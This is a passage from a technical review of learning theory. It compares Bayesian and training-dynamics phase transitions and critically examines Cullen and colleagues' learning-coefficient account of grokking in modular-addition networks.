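The exact results assume that the layers stay balanced and that their directions align with those of the target matrix. Experiments without these conditions showed the same qualitative behaviour. So in these networks, noise affects the timing but not the order. The path matters if training stops early, but it is still the path of an optimiser, and its endpoint does not depend on the history. This supports the path-dependent view less than the invariant sets do, because those can also change the endpoint.

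### Transitions in data and in time

Learning one singular value after another lowers the loss and makes the solution more complex. The posterior can go through a similar sequence as the number of examples grows. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen et al., 2023) compares such Bayesian transitions with the dynamical transitions during training. Cullen and colleagues cite this work for the sharp switch between basins at a critical number of examples, and for its use of learning coefficients to study both SGD and the posterior in toy models.

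The two kinds of transition need not coincide. In the example with two regions and $C = 0$, the posterior given 1,000 examples strongly favours the simple region. Gradient descent on the same examples will leave that region if it finds a path of decreasing loss to the complex one, because the complex region has a lower loss and the training loss does not penalise complexity. With enough noise, a run might also move from the complex region to the simple one. Therefore, even if the stages of training resemble the stages of a posterior, this is not evidence that SGD samples from that posterior.

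Grokking is an especially interesting transition because the training loss hardly changes while it happens. A network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Cullen and colleagues studied grokking in networks trained to add two numbers modulo a prime $p$. Each network had one hidden layer, whose units squared their inputs. They repeated their main experiment from 100 random starts, with $p = 53$, 1,024 hidden units and a little weight decay.

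Cullen and colleagues' explanation is that the network first settles in a basin that memorises the data and later moves to one that generalises, which has a lower learning coefficient and so more posterior mass. They estimated the coefficient throughout training from the training data alone. It rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new data increased sharply. The trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature, followed the coefficient until accuracy levelled off. The trace then began to rise, indicating growing sharpness, while the coefficient continued to fall, which suggests the network was still becoming simpler. The researchers suggest that continued training with weight decay simplifies the network further while sharpening the directions that still affect its output.

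The paper's formulas support this explanation less well than its measurements do. For a memorising solution with fixed hidden features, the coefficient lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$, where $K$ is the number of hidden units. For a generic generalising solution, it is $K(3p-1)/2$. With $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the memorising range is about 2,800 to 27,100 and the generalising value is about 80,900, whereas the explanation needs the generalising value to be lower. The formulas are not strictly comparable, because the memorising one counts only the last layer's weights. The generalising coefficient would also be lower if the solution effectively used fewer units, but it would fall below 27,100 only with about 343 units or fewer. The final coefficient did grow in proportion to $p$ and $K$, as the formula predicts, but the claim that it drops during grokking depends on the estimates from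 training.

Cullen and colleagues separate which basin has more posterior mass from when training moves there, and they have no theory of the timing. The posterior cannot explain the timing, because the dataset is fixed and its posterior is the same before and after the transition. The delay is compatible with both sampling and optimisation, since a slowly mixing sampler would take a long time to find the better basin, but so could an optimiser that fits the data first and then slowly reduces the weight-decay penalty. To distinguish them, one would have to train many networks for long enough to see how often they end in each basin, and compare those frequencies with the basins' posterior masses.
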